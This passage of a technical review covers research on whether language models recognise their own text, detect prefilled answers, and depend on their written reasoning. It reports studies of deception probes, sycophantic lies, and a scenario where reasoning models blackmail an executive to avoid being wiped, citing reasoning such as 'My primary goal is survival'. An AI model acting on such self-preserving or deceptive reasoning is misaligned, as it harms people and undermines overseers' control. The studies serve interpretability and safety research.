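| Qwen3-32B | 95.6 | 95.8 | 61.7 | 91.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 86.2 | 96.3 | 85.6 | 83.7 |

Probes that took the strongest signal across all tokens transferred well except in the Gemma models, where averaging across tokens removed most of the loss. Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that templates are nearly as good as a model's own reasoning. This holds for pooled probes, but the Llama and Qwen probes that read only the last token lost 15 to 36 points. The templates also differ from the model's reasoning in format and task, so the loss may not come from authorship.

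Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, came closer to isolating the effect of authorship. Their probes flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. They trained a probe for a Mistral model on either its own answers or those of Llama-3.1-8B, and the author of the training text hardly mattered for detecting these inventions, since the scores differed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

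Other tests show that transfer can depend on the layer. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), probes fitted on prompts and tested on responses scored 0.50 (chance) at layers 20 and 25 but 0.87 at layer 35. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when only the format changes. In Llama 3.3 70B, a truth probe fitted on plain text was at chance in chat format at layers 24 to 30 but scored 0.92 at layer 56. Using a deeper layer would not help with surprise and entropy, because G. and Lindsey found average cosines near zero in all 80 layers.

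Whether a probe transfers also depends on the property it detects. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* reports scores of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes fitted on instructed honesty or role-play and tested on a model's own deceptive behaviour. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that truth probes transfer to some tests of a model's own honesty but miss sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Successful transfer for one property is therefore weak evidence that probes for another property will transfer.

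### From a surprising token to an uncertain prediction

To see how one token affects the next prediction, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context, added a single token and measured the entropy before (H) and after (H′). They repeated this with tokens ranging from likely to unlikely. The results roughly followed a straight line,

(H′ − H)/H ≈ a·(S − H)/H + β.

The first term depends on how much more surprising the token was than expected. The constant β is the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected. The sensitivity a was similar in all conditions, but β was near zero on web text, for both the base and the instruct model, and strongly negative in chats. The table uses invented values, with H = 1 nat and a = 0.5.

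| Surprise of the added token | Next entropy, β = 0 | Next entropy, β = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 1.10 |

G. and Lindsey attribute the negative β to the chat format. But they took all the chat measurements at the first token of an answer, where many openings are possible. Any choice of opening probably makes the next token easier to predict, so β may partly reflect the position in the answer.

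In free running, this relation can reinforce itself. Sampling at a low temperature favours unsurprising tokens. These lower the entropy, which makes the next token even less surprising. G. and Lindsey found that the base model's entropy fell over time at low temperatures, stayed about level at a temperature of 1 and rose at a high temperature. Repetition may account for part of the fall, since Xu and colleagues found that repeated sentences become more probable with each repetition.

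To test whether the internal representation of surprise affects the output, G. and Lindsey pushed the hidden states towards the averages for low or high surprise, and output entropy fell or rose accordingly. When they pushed the states towards averages for entropies between 0 and 0.93 nats, output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats on chats and 0.06 on web text. A probe could therefore read entropy from these states even though changing them hardly affects the prediction. The two tests used different layers and strengths, so the sizes of their effects aren't strictly comparable.

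### Prefilled answers

A prefill is text placed at the start of a model's answer as though the model had written it. The model reads the prefill in open loop and then continues in closed loop.

G. and Lindsey paired open requests, such as "Think of a food", with specific ones, such as "Describe haggis". The instruct model's 50 answers to each open request covered far fewer topics than the base model's. The researchers then started answers with a few words the model had written for the specific request, such as "Haggis is". These words are on-policy after the specific request and off-policy after the open one.

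The instruct model's later text had higher entropy in the off-policy case in all eight domains. The order was reversed in the base model, perhaps because the prefill narrowed an open question. G. and Lindsey attribute the instruct model's result to a conflict with a topic it had already chosen. But the requests also differ, and the open one may leave more to decide even after the topic is fixed.

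Llama could also report prefills. G. and Lindsey told it that there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of its answer, and afterwards asked whether they had. They then replaced the cached attention data for the user's request with data from the paired request. In one test, Llama had freely chosen a food, but with data from the request about haggis swapped in, it reported a prefill that had never happened. The replacement had this effect in all eight domains for at least one starting time, and in five when it began at the first generated token.

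The reverse substitution also worked. With a real prefill, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was 0.56 to 0.99 in the five domains tested. After G. and Lindsey substituted data from the matching request, the probability fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth.

The replacement worked even after Llama had finished its answer. G. and Lindsey infer that Llama compares the answer with a stored intention only when it prepares its verdict. A simpler explanation is that the cached data contain the request itself. After the replacement, Llama might have an answer about pizza to a request about haggis, and this mismatch might be enough to explain the verdict. An earlier experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives better evidence for a stored intention. Injecting the concept of a prefilled word into the model's earlier states made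 the model accept the word as intended, although the text stayed the same.

G. and Lindsey also split the effect of the replacement into two parts. The part along the surprise and entropy directions left the verdict unchanged, and the remainder reproduced the full effect. The explicit verdict therefore seems to depend on a different mechanism from the one linking surprise to entropy.

In larger models, too, reporting a prefill and resisting it are largely separate. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, prefilled models with answers that argued against their usual preferences on harmless questions, such as whether they prefer indie or blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these prefills, depending on how the researchers inserted them, with no false positives. Across models, detection and a return to the usual preference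 correlated at only 0.08. Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made detection more likely in Anthropic's models but had little consistent effect on resistance.

Models sometimes seemed to detect inserted text because of accidental clues. One testing tool had left hidden formatting tags in the inserted messages, and removing the tags changed how often the models disowned the text. When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue an altered conversation, the models almost never mentioned the alteration.

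### Own text or merely predictable text

A simpler explanation for the entropy results is that a model predicts its own text well without identifying it as its own. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed a similar explanation for why some models favour their own answers when they judge quality. Most of the models they tested preferred text with low perplexity, meaning text the models could predict well. When the difference in perplexity between answers was the same, four of six models favoured their own answers about as often as those of others.

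Much of G. and Lindsey's evidence fits this account. If each model finds its own text the most predictable, it should have its lowest entropy there, and all five models did. The link G. and Lindsey found between surprise and entropy supplies a mechanism. The near-orthogonal directions are harder to explain by predictability alone, because they compared states at equal levels of surprise or entropy, so something else about the text, possibly its style, affects the states.

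The predictability of a text does not explain whether a model claims to have written it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found correlations of at most 0.16 between perplexity and that model's judgments of authorship. In most cases, a simple rule based on perplexity would have done better than the model. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026), a companion paper to G. and Lindsey's, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had very low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence but hardly ever claimed to have written them.

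These claims don't track true authorship either. Llama claimed authorship of its own summaries with a probability of 0.85 to 0.88, and of its base model's summaries with a similar probability. G. also had Llama write summaries in 22 personas, such as a librarian and a pirate. The higher Llama's entropy on a persona's text, relative to its entropy when prompted as that persona, the less often it claimed the text (a correlation of −0.81). Llama's claims seem to depend on whether it could have written the text in its usual voice.

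G. then pushed Llama's states along a direction related to entropy, and the probability that Llama claimed authorship ranged from 0.99 to 0.05, both for its own summaries and for human ones. This seems to conflict with the finding that prefill verdicts bypass the surprise and entropy directions. However, the prefill task concerns an answer in its original conversation, while G.'s task concerns a summary shown later, so explicit recognition may not have a single mechanism.

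Models from other developers do little better when asked directly. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models shown one piece of code at a time identified their own with 49% to 58% accuracy, where chance is 50%. GPT-5 identified none of 1,668 pieces as its own. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 write German chat messages and later judge whether a person or an AI had written them. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

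A model's hidden states may contain the information even when its answers are poor. *LLM Self-Recognition* (Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder, 2026) compared models' summaries of news articles with human ones, using the same ranking score as in the probe table.

| Model | Perplexity, with prompt | Perplexity, without prompt | Hidden states, with prompt | Hidden states, without prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
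| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2 | 47.9 | 99.99 | 99.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 99.7 | 32.3 | 100 | 99.99 |

Without the prompt, perplexity was no better than chance for Llama, and for Ministral it was usually lower for the human summaries. A simple classifier on the hidden states worked almost perfectly with or without the prompt. Because the only alternative author was human, the classifier may have learned to recognise machine-written text in general. Ackerman and Panickssery's model had a similar limitation. Once they equalised text lengths, it could still tell its own writing from human writing but largely lost the ability to tell it from that of other chat models.

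## Reasoning steps edited, replaced or regenerated

A model's predictions can depend on who wrote the preceding text, so rewriting a step in a chain of thought may change more than the content of that step. Such edits are still the main way to test whether the written steps lead to the answer, or whether the model would reach the same answer from the prompt and its weights regardless of the steps. The common tests can disagree, mostly because models often correct errors later on.

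### Three tests on one short calculation

Take a simple problem. A farmer fills 4 boxes with 6 eggs each, and then 5 eggs break. How many are left? A model writes:

4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19.

An experimenter wants to know how much the later text depends on "4 × 6 = 24". The results in the table are invented.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the rest fixed (open loop) | Changes 24 to 26 in the first step, supplies the rest of the original text and reads the probabilities | The probability of "24" at the start of the second step falls from 0.98 to 0.30, but that of "19" after "24 − 5 =" stays at 0.99 |
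| Let the model continue (closed loop) | Changes 24 to 26, deletes the rest and runs the model 100 times | 80 runs end with 19 and 20 with 21 |
| Resample the step (closed loop) | Deletes everything from the first step on and runs the model 100 times | All 100 runs end with 19 |

In the open-loop test, the supplied text still contains "24 − 5", so the model can calculate 19 without the first step. This test measures the step's direct effect and blocks any effect through later steps. When the model continues by itself, 80 runs might reach the correct answer, with 30 carrying on with 24 and 50 first writing something like "Wait, 4 × 6 is 24". The edit changes the text of those 50 runs but not their answer. When the model regenerates the first step, it gets 24 every time, so this test doesn't show what a wrong value would do.

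The tokens are a transformer's state, so the three tests differ only in which text they put into the context and which text the model generates.

### Measuring influence with the later text fixed

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) turned the open-loop test into a general method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They delete one step at a time, run the model once over the remaining text, and record the average log-probability of the tokens in each later step. They measure the deleted step's influence on a later step by the drop in the later step's average. The number of passes grows only linearly with the number of steps.

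Resampling takes far more computation. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) studied reasoning traces that averaged 144 sentences, and generating 100 new continuations from every sentence in a trace of that length would take 14,400 runs. The paper also tried an open-loop test that takes less computation, blocking all attention to one sentence and measuring how much the predictions for later tokens changed.

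Across 20 traces, the rank correlation between the open-loop and resampling results averaged 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because the resampling results are noisy and include indirect effects. But the correlation is too weak for the open-loop test to replace resampling, even though it takes less compute.

### Truncated and corrupted reasoning

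Many later experiments build on *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), in which Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks, with 100 samples of reasoning per problem. In one test they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another they had a language model insert a mistake, let the original model continue from there, and asked for the answer.

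The answer depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Inserted mistakes changed 52% of the algebra answers and 7% of the answers on the easiest science set, averaged over the position of the mistake. These figures may understate how often the model followed a mistake, because it had to pick one of the listed options even if its own result wasn't among them.

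Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not improve accuracy. The benefit of reasoning therefore didn't come just from the extra computation that more tokens allow. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

### When models follow a wrong step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, put an error in one step of reasoning that had led to a correct answer, deleted the steps after it and let the model continue. They sorted the continuations by whether the model carried on correctly without comment, corrected the error explicitly, or followed the error to a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model followed the error.

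| Test set | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |
| Continuations in total | 21,238 | 7,791 | 1,603 |

Gemma continued from the changed numbers in 64.5% of continuations on problems with several steps of arithmetic, compared with 3.9% on grade-school maths. The size of the error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number had almost the same effect as doubling it. Errors early in the reasoning spread more often than late ones (33.5% compared with 22.5%), partly because more text was left to write.

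Some of these rates are probably too high. Two people checked a random sample of the hard reasoning tasks and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The order of the three test sets stayed the same. The split between silent and explicit correction is much less reliable because it changed drastically with the wording of the labelling instructions.

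Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning is decorative on easy tasks and constrains the answer on hard ones. The claim about hard tasks is well supported. The claim about easy tasks goes further than the test allows, because the question and the earlier, correct steps are still in the context. A model that ignores "4 × 6 = 26" may have recalculated the product, and it might still rely on the original step when that step is left unedited. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserts errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 and scores the continued reasoning and the final answer separately. This is more informative because it can reveal cases where the model reaches the correct answer without correcting its written reasoning.

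Gemma's hidden states around the altered step predicted with up to 86% accuracy whether it would follow the error. But pushing the states along the directions used for this prediction rarely changed the outcome. The strongest setting changed it in 14 of the 57 cases where Gemma had followed the error.

### Doubt and repair

Reasoning models recover more reliably, at least on problems they can solve. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took 600 competition maths problems that all nine of their models had answered correctly. They interrupted each model's reasoning at five points with seven kinds of change, from paraphrases to random characters and false facts. They then sampled eight continuations for each combination of problem, point and change, or 168,000 per model.

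In most cases, more than half of the eight continuations still reached the right answer. Larger models recovered more often, and early changes did more harm. Recovering from irrelevant or misleading text sometimes more than tripled the length of the reasoning.

Paraphrasing the reasoning left its content intact but lowered accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to the loss of phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", which often precede a correction. Lanham's group had found that paraphrasing made little difference, but their model wrote only about four sentences per problem and did not regularly check its work in the same way.

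*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested the effect of adding doubt rather than removing it. Across 27,568 continuations by four ordinary instruct models, inserted expressions of uncertainty steered the models away from wrong paths. The paper concludes that these models mainly fail to notice errors while writing. That can't be the only reason they fail, because they solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when told where the error was.

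### Steps the model writes again

Bogdan and colleagues ran the resampling test on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten maths problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. For every sentence in a trace, they ran the model 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they kept only the runs where the replacement sentence had a different meaning, then compared the final answers between the two sets.

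Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. If 90% of answers are correct with the sentence and 60% without it, the divergence is

0.6·ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.1) = 0.31 nats.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt scored highest. When Bogdan and colleagues instead cut the reasoning off and demanded an answer, as in Lanham's test, sentences that carried out calculations scored highest.

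For example, one problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits of four bits each make 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three bits. Expected accuracy falls from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then jumps at the thirteenth, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. Forcing an answer at that point does not reveal the jump, because the model has not yet done the conversion. Much later, the model notices that 19 conflicts with its earlier 20 and works out why.

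A deleted idea can also come back. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled each time the idea reappeared, until it no longer did. They applied the method to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where a company plans to wipe its AI assistant, and the assistant learns that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used 20 traces from each model, all ending in blackmail.

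Sentences about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after one to four rounds. Their absence changed the distribution of outcomes by only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If there were two possible outcomes, raising the probability of one from 50% to 53% would be a change of about 0.002 nats. Macar and colleagues conclude that these sentences do little to cause the blackmail, though they accept that the text may not reflect everything inside the model.

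Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had larger effects, but this result is harder to interpret because the comparison keeps only runs where no similar sentence appears later. Runs in which no such plan reappears are less likely to end in blackmail, whatever the original sentence contributed.

### Moving reasoning to a different prompt

Macar and colleagues also tested whether a prompt still influences reasoning after the prompt has changed. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed the first part of that chain after the same question without the hint and let the model continue 100 times.

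The model gave the hinted answer more often as more of the chain was included. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The written text was therefore enough to carry the bias forward, and the model didn't simply return to the answer it would have given from the question alone.

It is less clear how much of that bias came from the hint, because all the selected chains had ended in the hinted answer. A chain that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would probably also bias the model towards that answer. Repeating the test with such chains would show how much the hint added.

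### Hand-written steps and the model's own

Macar and colleagues argue that hand-written edits can mislead because they are off-policy. A model may ignore or correct a sentence that doesn't fit its reasoning, and the experimenter may then wrongly conclude that such sentences have no effect. Text the model didn't write can also make its later predictions less certain, as G. and Lindsey found with prefilled answers.

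To test the argument, they inserted sentences that expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested alternatives. The off-policy sentences were written by hand or taken from other models or other runs of the same model. The on-policy sentences were generated by the model itself at that point in the text and filtered for the intended meaning. In the blackmail scenario, the off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the outcome, while some on-policy ones eliminated blackmail.

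The table shows what happened in the text just after each insertion.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, new plan | Maths, no effect | Maths, new plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Same model, at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

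In maths, the model most often ignored the on-policy sentences, so the argument doesn't hold equally for all kinds of reasoning. A sentence's origin can't matter in itself, because the model receives only the tokens. A more likely reason for the blackmail result is that the model's own sentences respond to the plan under discussion. For example, "However, that's speculative" is a specific objection to the step before it, while "But I'm not sure" could go anywhere. Macar and colleagues also gave an agent access to the model's log-probabilities and had it write sentences, but these still had weaker effects than the resampled ones.

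Resampling, however, can't test steps that the model would never write, and it seldom produces rare ones. If a model writes "4 × 6 = 26" once in 10,000 attempts, there is a 1% chance that it will appear in 100 runs. Jia and Mu concede that no model would write some of their edits, but they point out that models in use do receive wrong steps from elsewhere, such as faulty tool results, retrieved documents or the output of other models. Inserting a sentence the model wouldn't write is the right way to test how it handles such errors, while resampling is better for explaining an answer that the model reached by itself.

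### A direct answer and four kinds of reasoning

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proposes a comparison that combines several of these tests. The paper describes a language model as a machine with seven tapes, one of which holds the tokens that later steps can read. To find out how the model uses that tape, an experimenter would compare a direct answer with the answer it gives after

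- reasoning that the model wrote itself
- correct reasoning that the experimenter supplied
- the same reasoning with one small error
- irrelevant text of the same length.

If the model did better on the egg problem after irrelevant text than with no reasoning, that would suggest that extra tokens help whatever their content. If its results differed between the correct and the slightly altered reasoning, that would show that it uses the content. Comparing the model's own reasoning with the supplied version is harder to interpret, because the two may differ in style as well as correctness. The paper reports no results, but Lanham's rows of dots were an early version of the irrelevant-text condition.

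Boman also treats the choice of the next token as a separate stage, which receives the model's scores and, if sampling is on, random bits. This randomness complicates every closed-loop test above, because two runs can produce different results even when nobody has changed the text.

### Sampling as a choice with random numbers added

A model that samples its tokens needs random numbers from outside. One exact way to supply them is the Gumbel-max method. For every token t in the vocabulary, the computer draws a number u_t evenly between 0 and 1 and turns it into a Gumbel number,

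g_t = −ln(−ln u_t).

It adds this to the model's score ℓ_t (the logit) and picks the token with the largest sum ℓ_t + g_t. At temperatures other than 1, it first divides the scores by the temperature.

This gives exactly the usual probabilities. The quantity −ln u_t behaves like the random waiting time for an event that happens once per unit of time on average. Picking the largest ℓ_t + g_t is the same as picking the smallest value of (−ln u_t)/e^(ℓ_t), which is the waiting time for an event with rate e^(ℓ_t). When several such events compete, the chance that event i comes first is its share of the total rate:

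P(i) = e^(ℓ_i) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j).

This is the softmax formula. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because the two differ by the same constant for every token.

Suppose a model is choosing its next word from "So", "Next" and "Wait", and the computer draws 0.20, 0.70 and 0.50. The table gives the sums for the original text and for two edited versions.

| Token | Gumbel number | Original: probability, sum | Small change: probability, sum | Large change: probability, sum |
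|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | −0.48 | 0.50, −1.17 | 0.45, −1.27 | 0.30, −1.68 |
| Next | 1.03 | 0.30, **−0.17** | 0.25, **−0.36** | 0.20, −0.58 |
| Wait | 0.37 | 0.20, −1.24 | 0.30, −0.84 | 0.50, **−0.33** |

In the original, the model writes "Next", although "So" is more probable. With the same Gumbel numbers, it writes "Next" again after the small change but "Wait" after the large one.

Apart from rounding, the weights, the prompt and the Gumbel noise determine the whole free-running trajectory. The tokens feed back into the model, but the noise comes from outside the loop at every step, so a sampled run, unlike a greedy one, is not purely self-generated. The noise matters most where several tokens have similar probabilities, and has little effect where one token has a probability of 0.99.

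### The same noise after an edit

When an experimenter edits a step and samples a new continuation, both the step's text and the sampling noise change. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that keeps the noise the same. It stores the state of the random number generator at every step of the original run, then reuses the same Gumbel numbers to sample the text after the edit. This counterfactual continuation is the text that the same model and sampler would have produced if the edited word had been there.

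In one example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, and the researchers changed the name to Maeve. With new sampling noise, the story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed the same for longer, but Maeve then used a wish to bring back a lost love, whereas Lyra had lost everything. Only the name had changed in that case, so it affected the plot. Across 4,000 edited outputs from each of two models, continuations with the original noise were closer to the original text than those with new noise.

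Holding the noise fixed also makes it possible to detect changes that don't affect the average. Suppose a model answers correctly in 80% of runs both before and after an edit. The edit may have changed no answers, or it may have turned some right answers wrong and the same number of wrong answers right. Comparing runs that share the same noise can distinguish these cases. Chatzi and colleagues suggest using the method to find the parts of an output that matter for its conclusion, but they don't test it on chains of thought.

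However, the pairing depends on the sampler. Another common method divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then draws a single number to pick one. With a draw of 0.75, it also picks "Next" for the original text in the table, because "Next" covers the interval from 0.50 to 0.80. After the small change, "Next" covers 0.45 to 0.70, so the same draw gives "Wait". The two methods therefore give different answers about what the model would have written, even though both give every token the correct probability.

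The Gumbel method tends to keep the original word. Another word can replace it only if the edit raises that word's probability relative to the original's. In the table, "So" could not have replaced "Next" after the large change, because the probability of "So" fell by a larger factor than that of "Next". *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) warns that such counterfactuals always raise the probability of the observed token. After the small change, a new draw gives "Next" 25% of the time, but reusing the noise from runs that originally produced "Next" gives it again 83% of the time. Similar wording after an edit is therefore partly due to the method and is only weak evidence that the edited word was unimportant.

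When the random noise used to generate a text was not saved, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) samples Gumbel noise that could have produced the text. Many sets of noise values fit the same text, so one edit can have several counterfactual continuations.

Both approaches tie the noise to token positions rather than reasoning steps. If an edited run inserts "Wait, 4 × 6 is 24", every later step shifts by several tokens and receives different Gumbel numbers from the matching step in the original. After such a correction, reusing the noise does little more to keep the two runs comparable than drawing new numbers would.
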